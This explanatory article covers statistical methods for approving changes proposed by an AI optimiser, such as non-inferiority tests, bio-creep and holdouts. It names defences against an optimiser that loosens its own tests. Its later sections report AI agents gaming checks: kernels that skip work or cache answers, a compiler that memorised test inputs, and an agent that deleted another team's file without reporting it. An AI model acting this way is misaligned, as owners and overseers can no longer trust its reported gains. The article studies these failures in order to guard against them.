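### Setting the tolerance

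A test with a tolerance of 3 points needs about a ninth as many requests as one with a tolerance of 1 point, but it could accept a change that causes an expensive loss. At $15 per failed request, losing 3 points costs 45 cents per request, nearly as much as the agent costs. To risk no more than 5 cents per request, the company would need a tolerance of a third of a point and about 312,000 requests per version.

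Drug regulators have long faced this choice. They often can't compare a new drug with a placebo, because withholding an existing treatment from patients would be unethical. Instead, they compare it with the existing treatment and limit how much of that treatment's benefit the new drug may lose. To set the limit, the FDA first estimates the whole benefit from earlier trials, then decides how much of it would be acceptable to lose.

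One of the FDA's examples is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials showed that streptokinase, the existing drug, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a cautious lower estimate of 2.1. The regulators wanted reteplase to keep at least half of the lower estimate, so its trial had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase. The trial did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

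A software owner can reason in a similar way. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested models with weights stored at lower precision on 542 programming tasks. It set the margin at 3 points. The smallest gain from moving to a larger model was 5.2 points, so the margin couldn't hide a loss that large. The study's conclusions were the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, but that range is narrow, and a somewhat different margin might have changed some of them.

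The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says that researchers should fix the margin before the trial. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out an important loss, they should say so instead of choosing a margin they can achieve. The company's 3-point tolerance would go against this advice if its only justification were that 3,850 requests are feasible.

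The draft also says that researchers shouldn't widen the margin just because they assume the new treatment has other advantages. They should demonstrate those advantages and then weigh them against the loss. The FDA is more flexible and accepts that a wider margin may be justified if the trial shows an important advantage. Similarly, the support agent's owner shouldn't loosen the quality test just because they expect a cost saving. If the saving is real but quality falls by more than the tolerance, the owner can then decide whether to make an exception.

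#### A test that can't detect differences

Poor measurement makes a superiority test harder to pass, but it can make a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because it can hide harm by blurring the difference between the two versions. The FDA and EMA both warn that careless trials can wrongly show non-inferiority for this reason.

An AI judge can have the same effect. If the judge is right 85% of the time on good and bad answers alike, a true 3-point drop in quality is measured as a 2.1-point drop. A measured tolerance of 3 points would therefore allow a true drop of 4.3 points. The company should set the measured tolerance at 2.1 points, which raises the number of requests needed from 3,850 to about 10,100 per version.

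Where it is ethical, the EMA prefers trials to include a third group of patients who receive a placebo, because this shows whether the trial can detect a difference that is known to exist. The company could likewise include a version it knows is worse, such as version D with its 72% resolution rate. If the judge can hardly distinguish D from the baseline, its finding that a new version is no worse is weak evidence.

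### Getting more from a small sample

#### Paired runs

So far, each version has handled different requests, so one may have had easier ones by luck. Running both versions on the same requests removes this noise. The comparison then depends only on the requests where the versions disagree. If they disagree on a share *r* of requests and there is no true difference between them, the number of requests needed is *r* × (3.29/*m*)².

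Suppose two versions always resolve the same 70% of requests, and each has a one-in-three chance of resolving any other request. They disagree on about 13% of requests, so pairing them, by running both on the same requests, reduces the number needed for a 3-point tolerance from 3,850 per version to about 1,600. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing typically halves the variance, which is a similar saving.

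*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked a similar formula on real leaderboard data. It calculated how many questions would give 80% power for three pairs of models, and tests on resampled data then had power between 79.6% and 82.7%. But the models in each pair differed by 6 to 10 points, so the result is weaker evidence of the formula's accuracy for differences of 1 or 2 points.

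Pairing works for test tasks and replayed requests but not for live customers, because only one version can answer each live request. A replay can't show how a customer would have reacted to a different answer.

#### Repeated runs

The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. The gap between a configuration's worst and best scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choices.

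With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a two-sided test at the 5% level would need about nine runs of each version to detect a 2-point difference with 80% power, and about 36 runs of each to detect a 1-point difference. These numbers of runs account only for variation between runs on those 500 tasks, and a different set of tasks might favour the other version.

Repeating runs also lets the owner use fewer requests. In the paired example, five runs of each version on 320 requests give the same precision as one run of each on 1,600. Each version still produces 1,600 answers, but staff need to prepare correct answers for only 320 requests. If a change helps with some kinds of request and harms others, the result also depends on which requests are in the sample, and more runs don't reduce that uncertainty. Wang found that random variation in a model's answers is usually the larger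 source of noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compared agents on 15 tasks in six set-ups, using a non-inferiority margin of 10 points fixed in advance. It treated the results as 15 clusters instead of 90 separate comparisons, which made the interval wider. Four of the six set-ups failed the non-inferiority test because their intervals were too wide, which the paper calls "an underpowering statement and not evidence of harm". Two set-ups with the same model configuration gave differences of −13 and +13 points. The paper estimates that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

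Repeating measurements can be expensive. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured how much language models improved 27 separate harnesses over two rounds of changes. The results varied so much that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an average gain only if the gain was at least 6.4 to 6.7 points. Detecting a 3-point gain would take about 126 harnesses. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more.

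#### Sequential tests

A company can save requests by stopping a harmful experiment early, but checking repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If it runs an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level ten times as the data come in, and stops at the first significant result, it will get a false alarm about 19% of the time. A *group sequential test* keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each planned check.

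Spotify uses such tests to look for deterioration during an experiment, and tests for superiority and non-inferiority only at the end. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated 100 checks on a guardrail designed for 95% power. When a change worsened the metric by the full tolerance, the deterioration test detected it 92% of the time. The checks reduced a harmless change's chance of passing from 95% to 93%.

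The system in *AgentX* can extend an experiment when the result is unclear. A company should plan any such extension in advance, because adding data until a guardrail passes gives a harmful change extra chances to get through.

#### Estimating the expected loss

Alcain and colleagues, who work at Meta, say that many teams abandon non-inferiority tests because they can't get enough data. They propose calculating the *expected loss* instead, which is the probability that a metric got worse multiplied by the average size of the loss if it did. If the measured change is *x*, with a standard error of *s*, and the owner starts with no opinion about the true change, the expected loss is

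*s* φ(*x*/*s*) − *x* Φ(−*x*/*s*)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. If the measured change in the support agent's quality is exactly zero, the expected loss is 2.3 points with 100 requests per version and 0.36 points with 3,850. At $15 per failed request, these losses come to about 34 cents and 5 cents per request. Unlike the test for significant harm, this measure makes a change harder to approve with less data.

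Meta's researchers tried the method on 17 past experiments. Experts had approved 14 of them and blocked three. A limit of a 1% relative loss reproduced all 17 decisions, but the researchers had chosen that limit using the same experiments. When they left out each experiment in turn, the method matched all 14 approvals and two of the three blocks. Using the probability that the metric got worse alone did equally well, so the evidence for the new method is still limited.

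Expected loss is an average, so it can be small even when there is a real chance of a large loss. It suits a metric such as average cost better than one such as identity checks, where a single failure can be serious. Before seeing the results, an owner also has to decide how much expected loss is acceptable, just as with a tolerance.

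## What happens over hundreds of accepted changes

The tests described so far limit the risk in a single decision. An optimiser that proposes 200 changes a year requires 200 such decisions, each building on the version of the agent left by the previous one. Small permitted losses can add up, some worthless changes will pass by luck, and the optimiser gradually learns what is in the test.

### Permitted losses add up

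If each change may lower quality by up to 1 point, ten accepted changes that each lose the full point take the support agent from 80% to 70%. The non-inferiority test rarely passes a change that loses a full point, but half the time it passes one that loses half a point. Suppose the optimiser proposes 40 changes that each clearly save money and lower quality by half a point. About 20 pass, and quality again falls to 70%. None of those 20 decisions was a statistical error, because every loss was within the 1-point tolerance.

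Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*. The FDA's margin for the drug reteplase, for example, allowed it to lose half of streptokinase's estimated benefit. If regulators compared the next drug with reteplase and used the same margin, the new drug could lose the other half and be no better than a placebo. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated the same problem for medical software that keeps changing. Bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules with no guaranteed error rate. Rules with one controlled bio-creep and still approved useful updates at nearly the same rate.

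One remedy is to keep a fixed reference version, such as the agent in use on 1 January, and require every new version to score no more than 1 point below it. Apart from testing errors, losses then can't add up to more than 1 point. Later changes could still undo gains made since the reference was set, so the owner should raise the reference whenever a version proves clearly better, and never lower it. The company also has to keep the reference version running, which may be impossible once the provider withdraws the underlying model.

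The owner can also set a total allowance for losses, say 2 points a year. If each accepted change counts as a loss of its full 1-point tolerance, two changes use up the allowance. A tolerance of 0.1 points allows 20 changes, but each quality test then needs 100 times as many requests and would cost about $3.5 million. Measuring the accumulated loss directly is much cheaper. The company could screen each change with the 3-point test for $3,850. After every ten accepted changes, it could spend $34,600 on comparing the current version with the reference at a tolerance of 1 point. If the comparison failed, it could go back to the last version that passed.

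### Worthless changes get through

At a 5% error rate, a company that tests 200 useless proposals adopts as many as 10 of them. If the same search also contains 10 real improvements and the test finds nearly all of them, about half of what the company adopts is useless. Most of the useless changes do little damage at first, but each adds instructions or tools that somebody has to maintain.

Results are much worse without a statistical test. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied small language models that solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. The system kept an edit if the score rose on a fixed set of 40 questions. In one set of runs, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available, but the system still adopted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 fresh questions, between 72% and 100% of these edits did not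 help. The smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse, though this figure is uncertain because there were only three runs per model.

ZayxShawn's alternative, also called PACE, treats each comparison as a series of bets. The test starts with $1 and uses only the questions that exactly one version gets right. It bets half its money on the new version on each one, so the money grows by half after a win and halves after a loss. The system adopts the new version if the money reaches $20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss. A version that is no better can't make money on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however often the system checks. In the runs described above, PACE adopted fewer than one edit per run.

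With bets this large, the test misses small gains, because the money tends to shrink unless the new version wins more than 63% of the questions on which the two versions differ. If two versions of the support agent differ on 13% of requests, a gain of less than about 3.4 points would usually fail the test, even with unlimited requests. The 5% risk of a false adoption also applies to each candidate separately, as ZayxShawn acknowledges, so false adoptions can still accumulate over a long run.

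#### Limiting errors over a whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of even one false adoption in a whole run. One way is to run the *k*-th test at a level of 5% / (*k*(*k* + 1)). The first test then uses 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however long the run. But the stricter levels make later tests miss more real improvements. In one calculation with up to 512 comparisons, the chance of detecting a modest gain was 29% at the 5% level but less than 5% at the level of the tenth test.

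Whether the strict rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm false adoptions do. In a simulation of tuning a numerical method, a rule that adopted whatever did better on eight examples made at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The strict rule made none and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each change separately at the 5% significance level did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. In other simulations, the strict rule made fewer false adoptions than separate tests, but nearly all the ones it prevented would have had no effect. It also rejected more of the useful changes, so it ended with less improvement.

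TRUST, the method in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), instead limits the expected share of adopted changes that do unacceptable harm. In the paper's experiments, the limit was 30% over 30 rounds. With that limit, the first test uses a level of 1% by default, and the level rises by one percentage point with each adoption. A language model adjusts these levels so that promising changes get an easier test.

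They compared several rules on two models and three benchmarks, covering questions about texts and programming. These are the averages over the six combinations:

| Rule | Final gain | Adopted changes that didn't help | Real improvements adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% |
| Strict rule of Wu and colleagues | 2.8 points | 0% | 1% |
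| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14% |

The strict rule adopted only three changes in 30 runs, and a variant with a different statistical test adopted none. Adopting any change that scored higher did almost as well as TRUST in the end, even though nearly half the changes adopted this way were useless, because a few large gains outweighed many small losses. But progress was much less steady, with the largest fall from an earlier version averaging 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. Such falls matter a lot if every version answers real customers, but much less if the owner deploys only the final one.

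TRUST's formal guarantee is weaker than these results. The experiments counted only losses of at least 10 points as unacceptable, so the guarantee would allow a series of adopted changes that each lost 9 points. Gao and colleagues' formula for the total gain subtracts each permitted loss, so limiting false adoptions doesn't prevent drift.

### The optimiser learns the test

Each accepted or rejected proposal also gives the optimiser information about the test. Suppose the company always uses the same 400 requests, and three concern parcels left with a neighbour. The optimiser can try different wordings until the agent handles those three, then move on to the next group. After 200 rounds, the agent may do much better on the 400 requests than on new ones.

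An optimiser can overfit to a test even if it sees only its scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. A competitor submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, notes which submissions score above 50%, and combines those by majority vote. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers would score about 61% on the leaderboard but still 50% on other questions.

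#### The Ladder mechanism

Their remedy is to reveal a new score only when it is clearly better than the previous best:

1. Score the new submission privately.
2. If it beats the best released score by more than a fixed step, release the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, release the previous best again.

Suppose the step is 1 point and the support agent's best score so far is 80%. A new version that scores 80.6% leaves the released score at 80%, while one that scores 81.3% raises it to 81%. Because the released score can rise only about 100 times, it gives the optimiser little information about the test, however many versions are submitted.

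Blum and Hardt prove that the score the Ladder releases is very likely to be close to the true score of the best submission so far. With *n* test cases, *k* submissions and a suitable step, the error is at most proportional to (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). With 4,000 test cases, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions could therefore make the ordinary leaderboard's error ten times as large, but would raise the Ladder's limit on error by only about 11%.

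That limit is still too loose to be much use on a small test. With 3,850 requests and 200 submissions, it allows an error of about 21 points, even with the best choice of step. The Ladder did much better in practice, showing only a small bias under the random-answer attack. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a competition to predict the quality of photos. The ranking hardly changed, but the competitors had not overfitted much. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test only to check whether a new version is well above their previous best are already doing roughly what the Ladder does.

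An owner can get much of this protection by telling the optimiser only whether a change passed, because showing it which test requests failed would reveal far more about the test.

#### Reusable holdouts and fresh data

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues propose a *reusable holdout* in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It can check many kinds of result. The optimiser has full access to the training data but no direct access to the holdout data. When it submits a result, a program compares the figures for that result on the two sets. If they agree closely, the program confirms the result. If they don't, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added to hide the details of the holdout data.

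The number of results the program can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of times results on the two sets can disagree grows only with the square of that size. Once the optimiser has used up these disagreements, the guarantee ends and the owner needs new data.

The support company receives new requests every day, so it can freeze each candidate version and test it on requests the optimiser has never seen. The main cost is having somebody judge the answers. Wu and colleagues did something similar when training an image classifier. The second change they considered had gained 0.43 points on the images used to select it, but it lost 0.02 points on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool, so they didn't adopt it.

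New data can also differ from old data. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual methods for limiting errors over a sequence of tests assume that the data's distribution stays the same. If December brings many more delivery complaints, a change that passed in June may no longer be an improvement. Comparing the current version with the reference on December's requests would show this.

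### Weighing fixed failures against new mistakes

Optimisers often work from a list of failures, so their changes may fix those tasks and spoil others that the agent used to get right. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out how large the improvement on failed tasks must be to make up for this. They use three quantities, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

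- *Z* is the share of tasks that the current agent fails.
- *L* is the average gain on those failed tasks, multiplied by *Z*.
- δ is the largest average change, in either direction, that the owner allows on *retained* tasks, the ones the agent got right.

In the worst case, every change on a retained task is a loss, so

overall gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)δ

With a failure rate of 20% and an allowed change of 0.02, the possible loss is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, so *L* must be more than 0.016. Since *L* includes the 20% failure rate, the average gain on failed tasks must be more than 0.016 / 0.2 = 0.08. Out of 1,000 requests, the agent fails 200 and might lose up to 16 of the other 800, so the change has to fix more than 16 of the 200.

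The owner has to run both versions again to measure this. When the support agent in the paired-runs example doesn't resolve a request every time, it has a one-in-three chance on each attempt. If it retries its failed requests, it will therefore resolve about a third of them without any change to the agent. An owner who compared a new version's results with the recorded failures would mistake that luck for an improvement. To avoid this, Cai and colleagues run both the old and new versions again on the same tasks.

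#### The Two-Gate rule

In practice, the owner has only estimates of these quantities, with margins of error ε. The *Two-Gate rule* accepts a change if

- the estimate of *L* is at least a threshold τ,
- the estimated average change on retained tasks is at most δ, and
- the guaranteed gain, τ − ε_L − (1 − *Z* + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D), is positive, where *Z* is now the estimated failure rate.

With τ = 0.05, δ = 0.02, a 20% failure rate and errors of 0.005 each, the guaranteed gain is 0.025, or 2.5 points. With errors of 0.02 each, the guaranteed gain is slightly below zero, so no change would pass the rule until the owner collected more data or raised τ.

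The second condition is hard to meet if results vary between runs. With the support agent just described, two runs of the same version disagree on about 5.6% of retained requests. Comparing one run of each version would therefore give an average change of 0.056, above the limit of 0.02, even if the new version were identical to the old one. Bringing this figure below 0.02 would take about a dozen runs of each version.

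The guaranteed gains from the changes that the rule accepts add up. Ten accepted changes with a guaranteed gain of 1 point each raise quality by at least 10 points, even though each proposal depends on the ones before it. The chance that this fails is at most the sum of the error probabilities for every step, including those where the rule rejected a change. For the full guarantee, the owner needs new test data after each accepted change, and the mix of tasks has to stay the same. If the mix shifts, the guarantee shrinks by an amount that depends on the size of the shift.

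This prevents drift in average quality, but every accepted change could still worsen results for the same kind of request. The theory also covers only a single score, so cost and time need their own limits.

### Why improvement gets harder to certify near the top

The Two-Gate rule has a ceiling because an agent that rarely fails has too little room to improve. If answers are either right or wrong, *L* can't be more than the failure rate, even if a change fixes every failure. With δ = 0.02, the rule therefore can't certify any improvement once the agent is right about 98% of the time. If measurement errors take up another 0.02, the ceiling drops to about 96%.

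Better versions may exist above this ceiling. Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time, and a change fixes half its failures and breaks nothing. Accuracy rises by half a percentage point. But the Two-Gate rule rejects the change because it allows for the worst case, in which the change loses the full amount permitted on retained tasks, almost 2 points.

Cai and colleagues propose an alternative, the *Measured-margin rule*, which subtracts the loss measured for that change, plus a margin of error. It counts only the retained tasks that got worse, whereas the Two-Gate rule also counts those that improved. The new rule would accept the change in this example if the margins of error totalled less than half a point.

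Measuring an improvement precisely takes more data as quality rises. If neither version's results vary between runs, confirming that a change halves the failures and breaks nothing takes roughly 100 paired requests at 80% quality, but roughly 2,000 at 99%. Cai and colleagues prove a more general result for scores that allow partial credit. If the failure rate is fixed, the number of runs any reliable test needs in the worst case grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining room for improvement.

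Too little evidence can stop a search well before it finds the best available changes. In an experiment with data-science programming tasks, a system generated 288 candidate changes, but only two passed a test on 48 tasks. On separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the candidates seemed to meet the same target, depending on how the system had generated them, though these estimates are very uncertain. Further runs on those tasks showed that one rejected candidate had raised the success rate by at least 5.6 percentage points. This suggests that the search stalled mainly because the test was too small, rather than because the system had run out of good ideas.

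However, the experiment doesn't test the guarantee of overall improvement. Its target allowed an average change of 0.5 on retained tasks and required an *L* of only 0.05. By the formula above, those values guarantee a gain only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

### Rules that the optimiser can't change

All these methods assume that the test itself stays out of the optimiser's reach. Over hundreds of changes, an optimiser that could edit its own harness might also loosen the test, on purpose or by accident. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes software for running AI agents in which the developer writes the tests for each new capability before building it. Every release also has to pass all the earlier tests, whose number grew from 122 to 563. When the system proposes a change to itself, it has to meet five conditions:

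- The change brings a verified gain and passes a set of simulated attacks. A tie isn't enough.
- The optimiser can't edit its own acceptance criteria.
- The system records each adoption and can undo it in one step.
- The tests include fresh material, so the optimiser can't succeed just by fitting old tests.
- The decision depends on externally checked answers and ignores how confident the model says it is.

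Soni checked these conditions in a simplified model of the acceptance gate by going through all 72 possible inputs. Soni also tested the checker on five deliberately broken versions of the gate, and it caught all five. This is good evidence that the gate's logic is consistent. But the model takes as given facts such as whether a gain has been verified, which an owner has to establish from noisy data, so a gate with perfect logic would still adopt a worthless change that got a lucky score.

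Under a separate rule, the software can make its safety policy stricter by itself, but only a person can approve making it looser. This prevents a gradual loss of safety, but the policy could become too strict over time. If a support agent followed the same rule, hundreds of small restrictions could leave it sending most customers to human staff, unless someone regularly reviewed whether each restriction was still needed.

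In Soni's experiment, a small model raised its accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70% by adopting a strategy it had proposed. The gate rejected a candidate that only made the model more confident and another that lowered its accuracy. A simple comparison of accuracy would have led to the same three decisions, so the experiment provides little evidence of what the gate's other conditions add. A single run with such a large gain also can't show whether the gate would detect a 1-point improvement or remain reliable over hundreds of changes. Soni acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests, and plans to invite outsiders to attack the system.

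## How an optimiser can pass the checks without a real improvement

Even if an optimiser can't alter the tests, it may pass them without a real improvement, because the Pareto acceptance rule is only as reliable as its least reliable metric. A clock measures speed almost exactly, but correctness is usually judged by a limited number of tests, so the easiest way to gain speed may be to leave out work that no test checks.

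Suppose the support company has a program that calculates refunds, and an optimiser speeds it up by dropping a step needed only for orders paid partly with a gift card, which make up 1 order in 100. If the company tests the new version on 50 random orders, there is a 61% chance that none of them needs the missing step. In that case, the new version is faster and gets every tested refund right, so it passes. The company would need to test about 300 random orders to have a 95% chance of including one paid partly with a gift card. If all its test orders date from before it sold gift cards, testing more of them will not reveal the fault.

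Some of these shortcuts are deliberate, which makes them examples of the adversarial Goodhart effect. Others are ordinary mistakes that the tests miss, but they also leave the owner with a faulty program.

### GPU kernels that skip the work

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one calculation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. KernelBench is a set of 250 problems in which language models must write kernels that do the same job as PyTorch, a widely used software library, but faster. The standard check runs each kernel on a few random inputs of a fixed size and compares the results with PyTorch's.

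Those random inputs all lie between 0 and 1. In one problem, the kernel had to replace negative numbers with zero, but GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the test input unchanged. It passed because the test contained no negative numbers, and its reported speedup was 374 times.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported this case and retested kernels by seven models on larger, smaller or negative inputs. They also switched on a PyTorch setting that makes many calculations much faster with negligible loss of accuracy. GPT-5.5 had the best results of the seven, but its average speedup fell from 1.43 times to 0.88, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch.

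Most of that drop came from the faster PyTorch setting, not from cheating. On problems that chain several operations, that setting alone cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. The new inputs mattered more for single operations, where they cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17. An owner can therefore overstate a gain by comparing the new version with a needlessly slow baseline. Zhang and colleagues also measured memory use, which the original benchmark ignores, and found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch.

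#### Speedups of more than 1,000 times

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, had a team of AI agents write kernels for parts of large language models. In early work on one kernel, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000 times because the timing program kept reusing the same inputs and the agents had made the kernel cache its first results and return them on later runs. The researchers then banned shortcuts that depend on particular test samples and required agents that used legitimate caching to report the speed with and without it. The final kernel was 93 times as fast as a simple PyTorch version. In a contest's official evaluation, it was 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, an existing library of optimised kernels.

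But a huge speedup can also be legitimate. Another of the team's final kernels, which selects the 2,048 highest-scoring items from a list, was 1,101 times as fast as its PyTorch version. If the list has no more than 2,048 items, as in 69 of the 128 test cases, they all qualify, so the kernel can skip the scoring. GPT-5.5's kernel also skipped its work under a certain condition, but that condition didn't guarantee the right answer.

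#### The audit that found 39.5% of kernels faulty

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, ran much stricter checks on 2,638 kernels that a published system had already accepted, and found at least one fault in 62.1% of them. Some of these faults depend on how much rounding error the owner will tolerate. Faults that don't, such as crashing or giving different answers on repeated runs, appeared in 1,043 kernels, or 39.5%.

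That figure depends heavily on one check. When a calculation breaks down, PyTorch returns infinity or a marker meaning "not a number". In the audit, 868 kernels returned an ordinary number in at least one such case. Without this check, the share of faulty kernels drops from 39.5% to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs, but they argue that a replacement for PyTorch should behave as PyTorch does. Developers use these values to see that something has gone wrong, and a kernel that hides them can silently corrupt the results.

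The standard test accepted 1,487 kernels that the stricter checks rejected, while only 14 passed the stricter checks and failed the standard test. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 disputed cases by hand. They judged 16 kernels to be broken outright and 8 to have faults that depended on the rounding tolerance, and set 7 aside as out of scope. One kernel was about four times as fast as PyTorch because it reused the same memory for every answer, which also meant that a new answer could overwrite an old one.

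Many of these faults are probably just bugs, and the audit doesn't show how many came from deliberate shortcuts. It also doesn't rule out that AI can write fast kernels. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used safeguards against known shortcuts and let GPT-6 Sol refine each kernel 50 times. On 50 problems, its kernels were on average 2.16 to 2.34 times as fast as PyTorch, depending on the harness. GPT-5.5 couldn't refine its kernels, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable.

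### Where specialising ends and cheating begins

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, each combining a model with a harness, on the same 12 correct but deliberately slow programs. The agents had to speed up the programs without seeing the final correctness tests. A few reported speedups were implausibly large, so the researchers read the records of those runs to find out why.

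The researchers identified shortcuts in 7 of the 84 combinations of agent and program. One had a reported speedup of 493 times, while no verified result in the study exceeded 24 times. They discarded one of the seven results and repeated the other six runs with explicit rules against shortcuts. The new speedups ranged from none to 13 times. A single expert reviewed the suspicious cases, and the audit didn't cover every run, so there may have been other shortcuts.

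In one case, the agent worked out how the test would run the program and tailored the program to it. Programmers do something similar when they study how people use their software and speed up the most common operations. Cui and colleagues accept that tuning a program to a fixed workload can be sound engineering, but they propose that a benchmark should count a speedup only if it remains when the workload or test data changes.

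The same question could arise with the support agent. Suppose a third of requests are about where a parcel is. An optimiser that adds a quick way to answer them has specialised the agent usefully, but storing the answers to the 400 test requests would be cheating. If the optimiser tunes the agent to phrases that customers used last year, the gain is real only while customers keep using them.

Experts also disagree about whether it is legitimate to write a kernel for only one input size. Zhang and colleagues think it is, so they didn't vary the size of the inputs. Shah and Shrestha treat failure at other sizes as a fault, and found it in 18% of the kernels to which this check applied. Which view is right depends on whether the owner will ever use another size. The owner should therefore tell the optimiser in advance which features of the test will stay fixed in real use and which may change.

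### Large programs can pass every visible test

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). The agents could see tests that checked features one at a time, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, and a hidden test might do both in a single query. The written requirements covered both kinds of test.

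All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. For programs under 10,000 lines, the pass rate on the hidden tests was at most 21 percentage points lower. For programs over 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points in the worst case. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More capable models tended to have smaller gaps, but giving agents more rounds of work didn't reliably close them.

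Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap". The name fits one agent's 2,900-line "compiler", which had memorised the test inputs instead of compiling them, but it is too strong for many other cases, because an agent can build features that work separately and fail together without trying to game the tests. Whatever the cause, the gap measures how much the visible tests overstate quality.

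### Some models cheat far more than others

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). For example, one agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

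The December 2026 results, most of which appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), include these models:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the small differences near the top may not mean much, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be luck. At these rates, an optimiser making 200 proposals a year would cheat on about 2 of them if it used GPT-6.2 Astra, 8 if it used Claude Fable 5.2 and 126 if it used Gemini 3.8 Flash. The actual rates would depend on the task and on how easy it was to cheat.

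Gemini 3.8 Flash looked like excellent value in the desktop tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, though those results don't show whether it cheated. An owner who chose a model by speed, cost and quality alone could easily pick one that cheats often.

### A search that reduced cheating

Selecting by score doesn't always make cheating more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rewrites a research agent, which improves code by trial and error. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

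The researchers then tested the agents on GPU kernels, which had played no part in the selection. Each agent made kernels faster in an isolated speed test, and the researchers measured how much of the gain remained when those kernels ran inside programs that train neural networks. By this measure, the original agent cheated in 55% of 38 cases, a version from about halfway through the search in 39%, and the final version in 32%. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years cheated in 39%.

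A likely reason is that the system selected rewrites by their scores on private data. The research agent saw only public scores while it worked, so fitting its code too closely to the public tests wouldn't help a rewrite survive. In SpecBench, by contrast, the visible tests guided the search, which may be why more searching didn't close the gap. The final research agent also had a standing instruction that private data would decide its score. Srikanth and colleagues didn't establish which changes reduced the cheating. The fall from 21 cases to 12 is suggestive, but the final agent's three-case lead over the human-built one could easily be luck.

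One accepted change fixed a scoring program that had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. This was a useful repair, but a person should still approve any change to the scoring.

### What each defence misses

| Defence | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Programs fitted to the visible tests | Faults that the hidden tests don't cover either |
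| Changed workloads | Shortcuts that work only on certain inputs | Faults that depend on something nobody varied |
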